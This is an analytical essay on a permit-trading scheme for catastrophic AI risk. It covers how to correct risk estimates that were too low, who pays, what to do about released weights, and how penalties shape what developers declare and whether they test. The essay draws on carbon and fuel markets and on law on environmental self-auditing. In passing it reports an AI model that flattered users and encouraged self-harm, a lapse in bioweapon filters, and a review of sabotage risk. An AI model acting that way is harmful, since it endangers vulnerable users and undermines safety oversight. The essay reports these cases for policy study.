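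Whether a risk ends in harm also depends on luck. A drunk driver who gets home safely has behaved just like one who hits somebody, and most people would want to stop both. This is harder to see in the cinema example because the driver there is mainly risking their own life, whereas A is risking other people's. An insurer that discovers fireworks in a customer's cellar wants a higher premium without waiting for a fire. And after the worst catastrophes nobody could collect anything, so A would pay for those risks only if it were charged for the exposure beforehand.

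But judging A by what it risked could mean either judging its decision or charging it for the danger the public lived with. If the regulator is judging the decision, it should ask what A knew or ought to have known, and relying on an honest, careful estimate of 20 was reasonable even if the figure is now 60. If it is charging for the danger, A owes the full 20 however honest it was. The NRC's method is closer to judging the decision. Charging for the danger seems the better fit, though, because a permit is a price for imposing risk, not a fine for bad behaviour.

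These arguments support charging A for past months when its estimate was wrong from the start, especially if A could have known that it was wrong. Charging money at the permit price would serve deterrence and fairness as well as taking permits would, but only taking permits would maintain the multi-year cap. If the estimate rose because circumstances changed mid-year, A owes nothing for the earlier months, because it surrendered the right number of permits for them.

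A recent case at Anthropic shows how much can depend on this choice. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from the company's human feedback platforms, which about 50,000 people could access. Anthropic later had a model check every human message from the period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, and all but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

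Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, but it has revised its rating of the risk its models posed in February 2026 from very low to low. The gap was closed before the new rating, so Anthropic would have owed nothing for it if permits had covered only remaining exposure. Under the formula, it would have owed 11 permits for the eleven months if the gap had added 12 in a million a year.

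### What a quiet period is worth

The extra permits are still owed if the model has caused no catastrophe, but that record is evidence about the rate of risk, and evaluators already use such evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It added that its confidence came partly from the model's weeks of public use without a major incident.

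A quiet period provides almost no evidence about the rate of the catastrophe itself. Suppose evaluators think A's rate is equally likely to be 20 or 60, so their best estimate is 40. The chance of six months without a catastrophe is 99.999% at the lower rate and 99.997% at the higher one. After six quiet months, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 49.9995% under Bayes' rule. The best estimate falls from 40 to 39.9998, so A owes about 0.0002 fewer permits.

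Engineers have a rule of thumb for the same problem, which *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers (2026)* applies to computers in space. After a period with no failures, the upper limit on the yearly failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about three divided by the number of years observed. For A, six months without a catastrophe rule out only rates above six a year. Showing that the rate is below 60 in a million per year would take about 50,000 years without one.

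*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that with so little data, the answer depends mostly on what evaluators assumed beforehand. Reliability work often starts by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely, as *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) does for a lane-keeping system with no failures in 2,000 hours of data. For A's six months, that assumption gives an absurd best estimate of two catastrophes a year. The record is also biased. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) points out that engineers normally redesign a robot after a catastrophic failure, which makes the old data obsolete, so the data they can use are always free of catastrophes.

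Smaller incidents are much more informative because they should happen more often. Suppose a model at 60 would cause an average of two serious but limited incidents in six months, and a model at 20 would cause a third as many. If none occur in that time, the probability that A's rate is 60 falls from 50% to 21%, and the best estimate falls from 40 to about 28. That would be a real saving, but it assumes that small incidents and catastrophes rise together, which may be wrong if they have different causes. It also assumes that the incidents would be noticed. In Anthropic's case, the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging of flagged messages, so the absence of reports was very weak evidence until the company went back through the conversations.

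A quiet period is also little help in predicting how risky the model will be under new conditions. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues similarly that a lack of incidents under strict treaty limits is only weak evidence that looser limits would be safe. If A's model had few users in the first half of the year and millions in the second, evaluators could learn little about its risk in the second half from its record in the first.

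The regulator should let evaluators account for months without incidents when they revise the rate, and then apply the formula without reducing the result further. Lowering the number of permits owed a second time because no incidents occurred would count the same evidence twice.

### Released weights

A could cut its debt from 40 to 10 by withdrawing the model, but only if it still controlled every copy. When a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anybody can download and run it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight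 model that gets more than three million downloads a month. Taking such a model down makes it harder to find, but people can still use the copies they already have.

If A had released the model's weights, it would still owe 40 permits this year after withdrawing the model, instead of 10. The new safeguards would not help much either, since nobody has to install them on an existing copy. From next year, A would owe 60 permits a year for as long as people used the model and the estimate stayed the same. The rate might well fall as defences improve and newer models make the old one less useful to an attacker. If it halved every year from 60, the total would be 120 permits, compared with 30 for a hosted model that A withdrew after six months. The rate could also rise, because outsiders can retrain the model for dangerous tasks or connect it to better tools.

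*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, covers the case where a developer reclassifies a model as unacceptably risky after releasing its weights. Tse and colleagues say the response then has to move to the wider ecosystem, where, for example, hosting platforms can check who downloads the model and researchers can trace modified versions. Such measures could lower the estimated rate and therefore A's debt, but A would depend on other people to carry them out. A would also have trouble showing that they worked, because developers can't see how people use downloaded copies. Tse and colleagues leave open who is responsible when somebody modifies a released model to cause harm.

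The first declaration therefore has to be more cautious for an open-weight model. Tse and colleagues recommend judging such a model by the most dangerous version that a well-resourced group could make from it, since a small number of harmful training examples can undo its safety training. This would raise the declared risk and leave less room for a later increase. The rise could be large for the best open models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

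A developer can also delay publishing a model's weights, a step it can't reverse. Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model, then offered wider access through its own servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. If evaluators had tripled the risk estimate while the model was available only through Z.AI's servers, the company could still have switched it off.

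## When the developer pays

Developer A owes 40 more permits if its estimate was wrong from the start and it keeps running the model. The simplest rule is seller liability, under which A surrenders all 40. A chose the declared figure of 20 in a million and earned money by selling the 30 permits that seemed spare as a result. Carbon and fuel markets already apply versions of this rule to firms whose past figures turn out to be wrong, although they also avoid many corrections by waiting to collect permits.

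### Settling after the year ends

A power station in the European carbon market surrenders allowances for its emissions after the year ends. In the scheme's first decade, an independent verifier had to approve the station's emissions report by 31 March, and the station surrendered matching allowances by 30 April. The time between running the plant and surrendering the allowances is a reconciliation period. A station that expected to emit 20,000 tonnes and emitted 60,000 has made a bad forecast, but it has no past declaration to correct.

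California waits longer to collect most permits. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Annual Compliance Obligation*, a firm in the state's carbon market surrenders permits each year for only 30% of its verified emissions from the previous year. It surrenders permits for the rest at the end of a multi-year compliance period, which the 2013 rules of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air and climate regulator, set at three years.

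An AI scheme could copy this timing. If A surrendered its permits at the end of the year, a revision in July would just change how many permits it owed then. But the benefit is smaller than in a carbon market, because A's year-end figure would be another estimate, which evaluators might revise again in the spring.

When the regulator collects late, it is also lending permits to the developer. Suppose A runs its model for three years at a declared rate of 20, and in the third year evaluators find that the rate was 60 all along. A owes 180 permits. Under California's 30% rule, it would have surrendered six for each of the first two years and would still owe 168. With full settlement every year, it would have surrendered 40 and would still owe 140. If A went bankrupt before the final settlement, the regulator would lose 28 more permits under California's rule than under annual settlement.

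### Errors found after the books close

Verifiers miss things, so a regulator also needs a rule for mistakes that it discovers after a firm has surrendered its permits. California's is in the California Code of Regulations' *Compliance Obligation for Under-Reporting in a Previous Compliance Period*. A firm that under-reported its emissions by less than 5% owes nothing more. Above 5%, it owes the following:

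Extra permits = corrected emissions − original emissions − 5% of original emissions

The 5% works like an insurance deductible. A firm that reported 100 tonnes and emitted 106 owes one extra permit, not six. Under the same formula, developer A would owe 60 − 20 − 1 = 39 permits.

The firm surrenders the extra permits at the next regular deadline and can't be penalized for late surrender before then, so it has time to buy them. The regulator can reopen a report for up to eight years after the deadline for verifying it, which is practical because the California Code of Regulations also requires firms to keep their records for at least ten years. CARB's board approved a large set of carbon market amendments in May 2026, but the list of changes in its *Final Regulation Order* doesn't include the under-reporting rule.

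A 5% tolerance suits emissions that firms can measure. It would make little difference for AI, where a revision can triple an estimate. A regulator could widen the tolerance to 100% of the declared figure, but this would excuse A from 20 of its 40 permits while the public still bore the risk. It seems better to keep the tolerance small and use it only to avoid paperwork over trivial changes. Eight years also seems long for AI, since most models and perhaps some developers would no longer be around by the end of it.

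California's rule covers the missing permits. In *Bundesrepublik Deutschland v Nordzucker AG* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether a firm should also pay a penalty for an honest mistake. Nordzucker, which ran a sugar refinery in Germany, left 2,673 tonnes of carbon dioxide from drying sugar beet pulp out of its emissions report for 2005. The government had told the sugar industry in a letter that drying facilities were outside the emissions trading scheme. Boilerhouses that made steam for a refinery were generally inside it, however, and Nordzucker used its steam generator partly for drying. A verifier approved the report, which gave a total of 40,288 tonnes, and the company surrendered that many allowances on time.

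The German authority found the error after the deadline. Nordzucker corrected its report and surrendered the missing 2,673 allowances, but the authority still charged it €106,920 under the scheme's automatic penalty, which was €40 a tonne at the time. The court decided that the automatic penalty didn't apply, because firms were legally entitled to rely on a report that an independent verifier had approved, and a firm acting in good faith could not foresee what later checks would find. Member states could still impose other penalties, but these had to be proportionate and take account of whether the firm had been honest.

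Late surrender gets much harsher treatment. In *Case C-203/12* (2013), the court held that a firm that misses the deadline must pay the full automatic penalty even if it had enough allowances in its account at the time. The only excuse is force majeure, meaning events beyond the firm's control, and national courts can't reduce the amount. The German court that referred the Nordzucker case gave a good reason for the difference, which is that a firm can easily meet a deadline but will find it much harder to avoid every error in a verified report.

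The equivalent for A would be surrendering the 40 missing permits without an automatic fine, provided that an evaluator had approved the figure of 20 and A had acted in good faith. Good faith should probably require more of an AI developer than of a sugar refinery, because an evaluator depends heavily on what the developer chooses to show it, while a verifier can check a refinery's report against its fuel bills. A developer that held back a worrying test result shouldn't be able to rely on the evaluator's approval.

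*Nordzucker* also leaves a gap that an AI law should close. The company had already handed over the missing allowances, so the court didn't have to decide whether anybody could have forced it to. The court tied the duty to surrender to the figure in the verified report, which might have helped a less cooperative firm refuse. California's rule makes the duty explicit but is more lenient about the amount. Nordzucker's error was 6.6% of its reported emissions, so under California's formula it would have owed about 659 allowances instead of 2,673.

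### California's fuel standard

The closest working model for correcting AI risk estimates is another California scheme, the Low Carbon Fuel Standard, because firms in it trade for a year on an estimate. The scheme rates each fuel by its carbon intensity, the greenhouse gas released in making and using it, measured in grams per megajoule of energy. Fuels below a benchmark earn credits, and fuels above it incur deficits. One credit cancels one deficit, and each represents a tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent.

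Two firms can be involved in each correction. The "pathway holder" is the firm that holds the certified carbon intensity for a particular way of making a fuel, and is typically the producer. The "reporting entity" reports the fuel supplied in California and receives the credits. They are often the same company, but they don't have to be. CARB's *Final Regulation Order* (2025) for the fuel standard, together with guidance that CARB (2022) last updated in July 2026, describes how a correction works:

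1. The regulator certifies a carbon intensity for the fuel, normally based on 24 months of operating data. The pathway holder can ask for a margin of safety on top.
2. The reporting entity earns credits on the certified figure each quarter and can sell them.
3. By 31 March of the next year, the pathway holder submits its latest operating data. An accredited verifier checks the data by 31 August, which produces a verified figure for the year that has ended.
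4. If the verified figure is higher than the certified one, the regulator invalidates the excess credits in the reporting entity's account. The entity has 14 days to respond to the first notice, and the regulator makes a final decision within 30 days of that notice. If the entity's balance is then negative, it has 60 days to buy enough credits to cover it.
5. The regulator also charges the pathway holder a deficit of four times the exceedance. The holder must retire enough credits to cover this by 30 April.
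6. If the verified figure is lower than the certified one, the regulator issues the missing credits to the reporting entity.

The fourfold deficit and the refunds are new and apply to fuel reported from 2025 onwards. The number of deficits is 4 × (verified − certified carbon intensity) × megajoules of fuel ÷ 1,000,000, where dividing by 1,000,000 converts grams to tonnes. A pathway holder can avoid the fourfold deficit for the first two years if the verified carbon intensity exceeds the certified one only because the official calculator changed.

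CARB's guidance gives the example of a fuel producer whose fuel has a verified carbon intensity of 20. The producer adds a margin of 5 and reports its 2025 fuel at a certified figure of 25. In autumn 2026, a verifier puts the 2025 figure at 30, which is 5 above the certified figure.

The example doesn't give a quantity of fuel, so suppose the producer sold a billion megajoules, or about 7.7 million gallons of renewable diesel, and also reports its own fuel. Each gram per megajoule of carbon intensity then accounts for 1,000 credits, so the regulator invalidates 5,000 credits.

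Whether the producer also faces the fourfold charge depends on the margin it chose in autumn 2025 for its next certification. The new rules took effect halfway through 2025, and as a transitional measure CARB compares that margin with the 2025 exceedance. If the producer chose a margin of 10, it covers the exceedance of 5, and the producer loses only the 5,000 credits. If it chose a margin of 3, CARB charges it for the full 5, not just the 2 above its margin. This adds a deficit of 20,000 credits, for a total loss of 25,000. If its sales were spread evenly over the year, the producer would have earned about 59,000 credits in 2025, so it would lose more than 40% of them for a carbon intensity 20% above the certified figure.

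If the verified figure had been 22 instead of 30, the producer would have received 3,000 more credits. But refunds are slow. According to the trade publication Biobased Diesel, a firm that was too cautious in the second quarter of 2026 won't get its missing credits until the third or fourth quarter of 2027.

When the pathway holder and reporting entity are separate companies, the reporting entity loses the 5,000 credits even though somebody else supplied the wrong figure. The holder faces only the fourfold charge. A reporting entity would be wise to get a promise of compensation in its contract with the producer. Firms that bought the credits don't lose them at this stage, because the regulator first takes credits from the account of the firm that generated them.

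The first corrections under the new rules are still under way. CARB scheduled verification of the 2025 figures to finish in September 2026, with refunds to follow in the autumn. Pathway holders have until 30 April 2027 to cover any deficits, so it won't be clear until then how reliably they do so.

The fuel standard is a good model for the procedure, especially its short deadlines and the chance to respond before a decision becomes final. It is weaker evidence that corrections to AI risk estimates would go smoothly. A fuel producer can dispute a verified figure with gas bills and production records. If a developer disputes an increase in its risk estimate from 20 to 60 in a million, neither it nor the regulator has evidence as reliable as those records.

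### Why the developer should usually pay

The developer is in the best position to get the declared figure right. It can run more tests before launch and see how people use the model afterwards. When Anthropic discovered that its biological weapons filters had been off for some of its traffic, it could search the conversations for misuse, which a firm that had bought its spare permits could not have done.

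A can also reduce the number of extra permits it owes by withdrawing the model or adding safeguards. If B had to surrender them instead, A would lose this reason to act, and B could do nothing about A's model.

The argument from knowledge is weaker when the risk estimate rises because the world has changed. A may have been unable to predict that a government would repeal its screening law for synthetic DNA. But A can still decide whether to keep running the model under the new conditions, so it makes sense for A to surrender the extra permits for the remaining months.

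### A developer that can't pay

Seller liability only works if the seller can pay. If the catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage, one permit covers $1 million of expected damage. If permits sold for that amount, A's 40 permits would cost $40 million, which a large developer could probably afford. But the price could be much higher when permits are scarce, and the finding that triples A's estimated risk could also force A to withdraw the model that brings in most of its revenue.

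Carbon regulators have had to collect from firms that had already failed. *Bitter v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2015) concerned a German brickworks that stopped operating in September 2011 and entered insolvency proceedings that November. The firm had emitted about 3,300 tonnes of carbon dioxide that year, but the allowances for them weren't due until the following April. The German authorities treated the insolvency administrator, Sandra Bitter, as the plant's operator and asked her to report the emissions and surrender the allowances. She replied that the debt was just another claim on the failed company. The authorities then fined the company €332,300, or €100 for each tonne.

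The Court of Justice upheld the €100 rate as proportionate. The German court hadn't asked whether the administrator had to pay the fine before the firm's other debts, so the case doesn't show that the authorities could collect it. Whether they can collect a fine matters more than its size, because penalizing a company with no money won't produce any permits, and a fine that ranks alongside ordinary debts mostly takes money from the other creditors.

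CARB's rules for California's fuel standard classify deficits as regulatory obligations in a bankruptcy, presumably so that a failed firm can't write them off like unpaid bills. A federal bankruptcy court isn't bound by that classification and might disagree. A firm that plans to dissolve must first retire enough credits to cover its deficits, but this rule does little if the firm has no credits and no money to buy them.

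The fuel standard handles firms that change hands better, through successor liability. The new owner takes on any net deficits and must report for the whole period, including the months before the sale. The previous owner must hand over the records needed for this report. Both must tell the regulator about the sale within 30 days.

An AI scheme would need a broader version, because the valuable parts of a developer are easy to separate from the company. A rival could buy A's model and hire its engineers, leaving the permit debt in a company with no other assets. To prevent this, the law could attach the debt to the model, so that whoever runs the model takes it on. Buyers would then investigate A's tests before agreeing on a price, which is useful in itself, but the risk that evaluators revise the estimate again might deter some of them. The rule also wouldn't help if nobody wanted to take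 over the model. A developer that released the weights and then closed would leave copies running all over the world and no successor to take on the debt.

Deposits cover that case better. A regulator could require each developer to hand over money or permits when it declares its risk, and return them if the estimate holds up. It is hard to decide how large the deposit should be. If it had to equal the declared risk, A would surrender 20 permits, deposit 20 and have only ten left to sell. After the revision to 60, the deposit would cover half of the 40-permit debt. Covering the whole debt would take a deposit of 40 permits, but A has only 30 left after its first surrender. It would have to buy ten more from somebody else, and B would get no permits.

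If the regulator kept each year's deposit of 20 permits for an eight-year look-back period, it would eventually hold 160 of A's permits, more than the whole market receives in three years. A deposit therefore has to be small or short. One that lasted until the first serious reassessment, perhaps six months or a year after launch, would cover the errors that evaluators find early without tying up most of the market's permits.

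### No permits on sale

A may be unable to surrender the extra permits even if it has plenty of money. In the example, the regulator issued 50 permits for the year, and A and B have already surrendered all of them, so A can't buy the 40 more it needs.

The fuel standard hasn't had this problem so far. CARB (2026) reports that all 88 firms with deficits in 2025 met their obligations for that year, and that firms had saved 39.69 million credits. But the saved total fell by 8.46% in the first quarter of 2026, according to OPIS's *California LCFS Cumulative Credit Bank Reduced by 8.46% in Q1 2026* (2026). At that pace, it would run out in about three years. A shortage of credits also encourages firms to supply more clean fuel, which creates new credits. Under a fixed cap on AI risk, a developer that makes its model safer frees up existing permits but doesn't create new ones.

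This is also why an AI scheme couldn't simply copy the fuel standard's charges. Under those charges, A would have to surrender the 40 missing permits and another 160 for the fourfold deficit, and the total of 200 equals the entire market's cap for four years. A regulator that wanted to charge A more than the missing 40 would have to take most of the extra in money.

If the fuel standard ever runs short of credits, CARB's rules provide for a "clearance market" between June and August. Firms with spare credits offer them at or below a maximum price, which was $200 in 2016 and rises with inflation. The maximum matters because a firm that must buy by a deadline is easy to overcharge. If the offers don't cover all the deficits, CARB can issue some credits early and deduct them from what it gives electricity utilities in later years. A firm that still can't cover its deficit gets up to five years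 to do so, at 5% annual interest charged in credits. It has to meet each new year's obligation in full before it can put credits toward the old deficit.

Suppose A gets the same terms, the cap stays at 50 permits a year and B still needs 30. That leaves 20 a year for A. To clear its debt with interest in five equal instalments, A must surrender just over nine permits a year, which leaves fewer than 11 for its own model. A would have to cut the model's risk from 60 in a million to less than 11 in a million, or take it off the market for most of each year. If A outbids B for permits instead, B has to cut back. Seller liability makes A responsible for finding the permits, but because the cap is fixed, other developers can't use any permit A finds.

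It would be better to stop A from selling permits it may soon need. In the European carbon market, a firm without a verified report by 31 March couldn't transfer any allowances until it had one. California's fuel regulator can freeze an account as soon as it suspects an error, and firms with unpaid deficits from earlier years can't sell credits. If A had been required to keep its 30 spare permits until the mid-year reassessment, it would have been short by only ten.

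B would have to wait six months for permits that A may not need. This is harsh on a developer that has done nothing wrong, and if most first estimates proved accurate, it would delay many safe models to prevent a few sales of permits that the seller later needed. A reasonable compromise might be to let A sell some of its surplus at launch and the rest after the reassessment. If A had kept half of its 30 permits, it would have needed to find 25 more instead of 40.

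## How penalties and refunds change what developers declare

Making developer A hold back some of its spare permits limits the damage if A understates its model's risk, but it would be better if A had no reason to understate it. Whether A has a reason depends mostly on how many permits it owes for a shortfall, how likely anyone is to discover the shortfall, and whether A gets permits back if it overstated the risk.

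### What a cost-minimising developer declares

Let d be the declared risk, V the later estimate and q the chance that evaluators make a later estimate at all. If V is above d, A owes k permits for each one in a million of shortfall, so k = 1 means that it just replaces the missing permits. Suppose for now that A gets nothing back if V is below d, and that the price of permits stays constant. A's expected cost, counted in permits, is

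C = d + qk · E[max(V − d, 0)]

where E is the average over all the values that A thinks V could take. Declaring one more unit of risk costs A one permit for certain. It saves k permits if evaluators re-estimate the model and find a shortfall, which has probability q × P(V > d). A therefore raises its declaration until the expected saving has fallen to one permit:

P(V > d) = 1/(qk)

So A doesn't declare its best estimate. It picks the figure that a later estimate would exceed with probability 1/(qk). (Operations researchers know this as the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to decide how many papers to stock before knowing the demand.)

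Suppose A thinks that V is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 100 in a million, which gives an average of 60. With k = 4, the formula gives these results:

| Chance of a re-estimate (q) | Chance that V would exceed the declaration | What A declares | A's expected cost in permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80 | 90 |
| 1/2 | 50% | 60 | 80 |
| 1/4 | 100% | As little as it can | 60 |
| 1/10 | 100% | As little as it can | 24 |

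(At exactly 1/4, A pays the same for any declaration up to 20, so it has nothing to lose by choosing the lowest. The last row assumes that it can declare zero. In practice, the floor is whatever the evaluator will approve.)

A's declaration depends only on qk, the share of models that evaluators re-estimate (q) times the multiple charged (k). A fourfold charge makes A cautious if evaluators re-estimate every model, but A declares almost nothing if they re-estimate one in ten. A regulator that wants A to declare the middle of its range needs qk = 2, which means a multiple of two if evaluators re-estimate every model and 20 if they re-estimate one in ten.

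One-for-one replacement fails this test at any rate of checking. If q is 1/2 and k is 1, A gives up 30 permits on average if it declares nothing and 65 if it declares its honest average of 60. Even if a re-estimate is certain, A gives up an average of 60 permits if it declares nothing and 70 if it declares 60, because it doesn't get the excess back when V turns out to be lower than 60. Declaring nothing also lets A sell or use the permits in the meantime. California's carbon market can use roughly one-for-one replacement, presumably because verifiers check measurable emissions every year before the firm settles its account.

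### Refunds and margins of safety

Now suppose the regulator also returns one permit for each unit by which A declared too much. For k above 1, A's best declaration becomes the one at which

P(V > d) = (1 − q)/(q(k − 1))

If a re-estimate is certain, the right-hand side is zero and A declares 100, the top of its range. On average it gets 40 permits back, so it pays 60. Declaring 80 would cost it 67.5 on average, since it would sometimes pay the multiple. The only drawback of declaring 100 is that it ties up permits until the refund arrives. If tying up a permit costs 10% of its price, A declares about 97 instead.

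A refund has much less effect when re-estimates are rare, because A gets the refund only if somebody re-estimates the model. With k = 4 and a one in two chance of a re-estimate, the refund raises A's declaration from 60 to 73. If the chance is one in four or lower, A still declares as little as it can.

A high declaration also keeps permits from everyone else. The 40 permits that A gets back on average go unused until they are refunded, and the whole market in the earlier example issues only 50 a year.

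California's fuel standard handles this better than a single declared number would, because it separates the producer's margin of safety from the verified estimate. According to CARB, the producer can change the margin until the verifier submits its statement, so the producer already has most of a year's new data when it chooses.

The formula predicts generous margins there, given yearly verification, refunds and the fourfold deficit. Biobased Diesel calls the margin a kind of insurance for plants that start and stop often or use variable feedstocks, but warns that too much caution hurts cash flow. Caution used to cost firms more because, under the earlier text of the California Code of Regulations, the regulator could put the credits from an overstated figure into a buffer account it controlled instead of giving them to the firm.

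An AI scheme could likewise have developers state their best estimate and their safety margin separately. Developer A would state a best estimate of 60 and a margin of 20, then surrender 80 permits. Because A pays for the total, it has little financial reason to distort its best estimate, although a low one would still look good to customers. The regulator could add up the best estimates to see how much risk developers think they are running, which it couldn't do if each figure included an unknown margin.

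### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that A can surrender every permit it owes. If A has spent most of its money by the time of the revision and can find only 40 more permits, it surrenders at most 40 by declaring nothing, compared with 80 before any revision if it declares 80. Raising the multiple from four to ten does not deter a developer that a multiple of four would already bankrupt, so deposits matter more than multiples for developers with few assets.

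It also assumes a constant price. If permits cost twice as much after the revision, a multiple of four works like a multiple of eight, and A declares 90 instead of 80 when a re-estimate is certain. Such a price rise could easily happen, because one discovery can raise the estimates for many models at once, and all their developers would then need more permits. If A expects the price to fall to a quarter of its earlier level, the multiple works like one-for-one replacement and A declares low. A permit refunded after the permit year has ended is worthless unless the regulator lets A use it later.

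The assumption that A can't influence V is the least likely to hold for AI, because A supplies much of the evidence that evaluators use. With a multiple of four, each reduction of one in a million in the revised estimate saves A four permits, so A would rationally spend up to the value of four permits on experts and lawyers to secure it. A higher multiple makes A declare more carefully, but it also makes A contest the revised estimate harder. A can also make a re-estimate less likely by not producing the evidence that would prompt one, and the cheapest way to do that is to stop testing.

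### Paying for bad news

Whether a multiple encourages testing depends on when the test happens. In the table's case where a re-estimate is certain and A gets no refund, A would surrender 60 permits on average if it could learn V exactly before declaring, compared with 90 if it could not. A good test before launch is therefore worth up to 30 permits to A. A refund removes most of this benefit, because a developer that skips the test, declares 100 and waits for the refund also surrenders 60 on average.

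After the declaration, the incentive to test reverses. Suppose developer A has declared a rate of 20 and now thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 20 or 100. If it is 100, outside evaluators have a one in four chance of discovering it, whereas A's own test would reveal it and the result would certainly reach the regulator. If A must surrender four permits for each one it under-declared, it expects to owe 160 permits if it tests and 40 if it doesn't. Knowing about the danger might let A reduce it, but the reduction would have to save more than 120 permits on average to make the test worthwhile.

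In its simplest form, ordinary liability law avoids this problem. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, considered a firm that has to pay for all the harm it causes. He found that such a firm investigates its risks as much as society would want, according to Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*. Ignorance doesn't reduce what the firm pays, because it owes for any harm it causes whether or not it looked for the danger. Under a permit system, however, A pays for an estimate of the risk, which may stay low until somebody looks.

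Insurance can undermine the result even for ordinary liability. In Bajtelsmit and Thistle's model, a firm may refuse free information about its risk. A firm that doesn't know whether its activity is safe or dangerous can buy insurance at an average price, but if it finds out, it might learn that it belongs in the expensive group. A developer that could insure against upward revisions might also prefer not to know how risky its model is.

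Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, drop the assumption that a company's investigation of its own conduct has no effect on its chance of punishment. Their example is the Coors Brewing Company, which discovered during a costly review of its Colorado brewery that spilled beer was releasing illegal amounts of ethanol. The state health department then used the company's disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines for emissions the department would never otherwise have known about.

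Suppose, in their model, that a regulator catches a violation 30% of the time if the firm has investigated itself, because investigations leave documents and witnesses, and 15% of the time if it hasn't. With a fine of three and a third times the harm, a firm that has investigated faces an expected fine equal to the harm, so it fixes whatever is worth fixing. But a firm that hasn't investigated faces an expected fine of only half the harm. Raising the fine for every firm to correct this would make the expected fine too high for those that have investigated.

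A duty to disclose can reduce testing further. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. Firms that aren't liable for harm learn less when they must publish their results than when they can withhold the bad ones. Either rule can be better for society, because mandatory disclosure makes firms report bad results but leads to less testing. The choice of rule doesn't matter if firms fully compensate every injured customer, because customers then have no reason to care about the risk. That exception doesn't apply to a catastrophe, because the developer would be unable to compensate the victims, and most of them may never have been its customers.

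### Getting developers to look

Polinsky and Shavell say that if a government could perfectly control how much firms test, it should make them disclose everything. For AI, this suggests mandatory re-testing on a fixed schedule. A could no longer save permits by avoiding a required test, and q would rise to about 1, so a multiple of two would be enough to get a reasonable declaration. But regulators don't know everything worth testing. Polinsky and Shavell note that US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and don't require any test of how long the cables last. A list of mandatory AI tests would have similar gaps. OpenAI built its decoy test only after the Hugging Face breach, and a list written a few months earlier would probably not have included anything like it.

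Another approach is to charge more for shortfalls that a developer never looked for. Pfaff and Sanchirico would set the fines so that the expected amount equals the harm whether or not the firm investigated. With the detection rates above, that means a fine of three and a third times the harm for a firm that looked and six and two thirds for one that didn't. Since a regulator often can't see how hard a firm looked, they propose using the way it discovered the violation as a clue. In their example, documents reveal 70% of the violations that regulators catch at firms that investigated, but only 20% at firms that didn't. The regulator charges a low fine when it finds such documents and eight times the harm when it doesn't. (They give the low fine as a third of the harm, but the sums only work if it is one and a third.)

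For A, this would mean a lower multiple if evaluators found the shortfall in the company's own test records. Developers might respond by running many superficial tests just to have records. Pfaff and Sanchirico also suggest an extra fine for problems the firm would have fixed had it known about them. That seems easier to apply to AI, at least for dangers that a cheap, well-known test would have revealed and an ordinary safeguard would have stopped.

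The regulator could also lower the multiple for shortfalls that a developer reports itself. But if the lower multiple is one, A can declare almost nothing, test after launch and then replace the missing permits one for one. If it is two, A will report a shortfall it knows about only if it expects to owe more by keeping quiet. If outsiders would discover the shortfall one time in four, the multiple for unreported shortfalls therefore has to be above eight. For a shortfall of 40, A would owe 80 permits if it reported the shortfall and more than 320 if it was caught, so most of the penalty would again have to be in money.

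Murphy and Stranlund tested this trade-off on 180 students in *An Investigation of Voluntary Discovery and Disclosure of Environmental Violations* (2005). Each student chose the probability of an accident, and riskier choices earned more money. The software audited students 60% of the time and fined them $2.50 if it found an accident, so the expected fine for an unreported accident was $1.50. In some rounds, students could report an accident and pay a smaller, certain fine.

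When students knew for free whether they had had an accident and could report it for a $1.50 fine, the expected number of accidents was 91.2, about the same as the 91.7 without reporting. The expected number of audits fell from 108 to 82. When students had to pay 20 cents to find out, Murphy and Stranlund cut the fine for reported accidents to 97 cents to compensate. Expected accidents rose to 98.5, while audits fell to 72.5. The lower fine seems to have caused the increase in accidents, because they rose further, to 111.6, when students paid the same 97 cents but could find out for free. Students playing for a few dollars are weak evidence about AI companies, but the result fits the declaration formula, since a discount large enough to cover the cost of finding out also reduces the penalty for carelessness.

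Field evidence comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which in the 1990s began discounting fines for firms that find, report and correct their own violations. The EPA cuts the punitive part of the fine by 75% or 100%, but still charges for whatever the firm gained by breaking the rules. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) compared the violations that firms reported under this policy with those in the EPA's ordinary cases. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-reported violations and 17% of those in ordinary cases. Before any discount, the average fine was $5,674 for self-reported violations and $17,800 in ordinary administrative cases.

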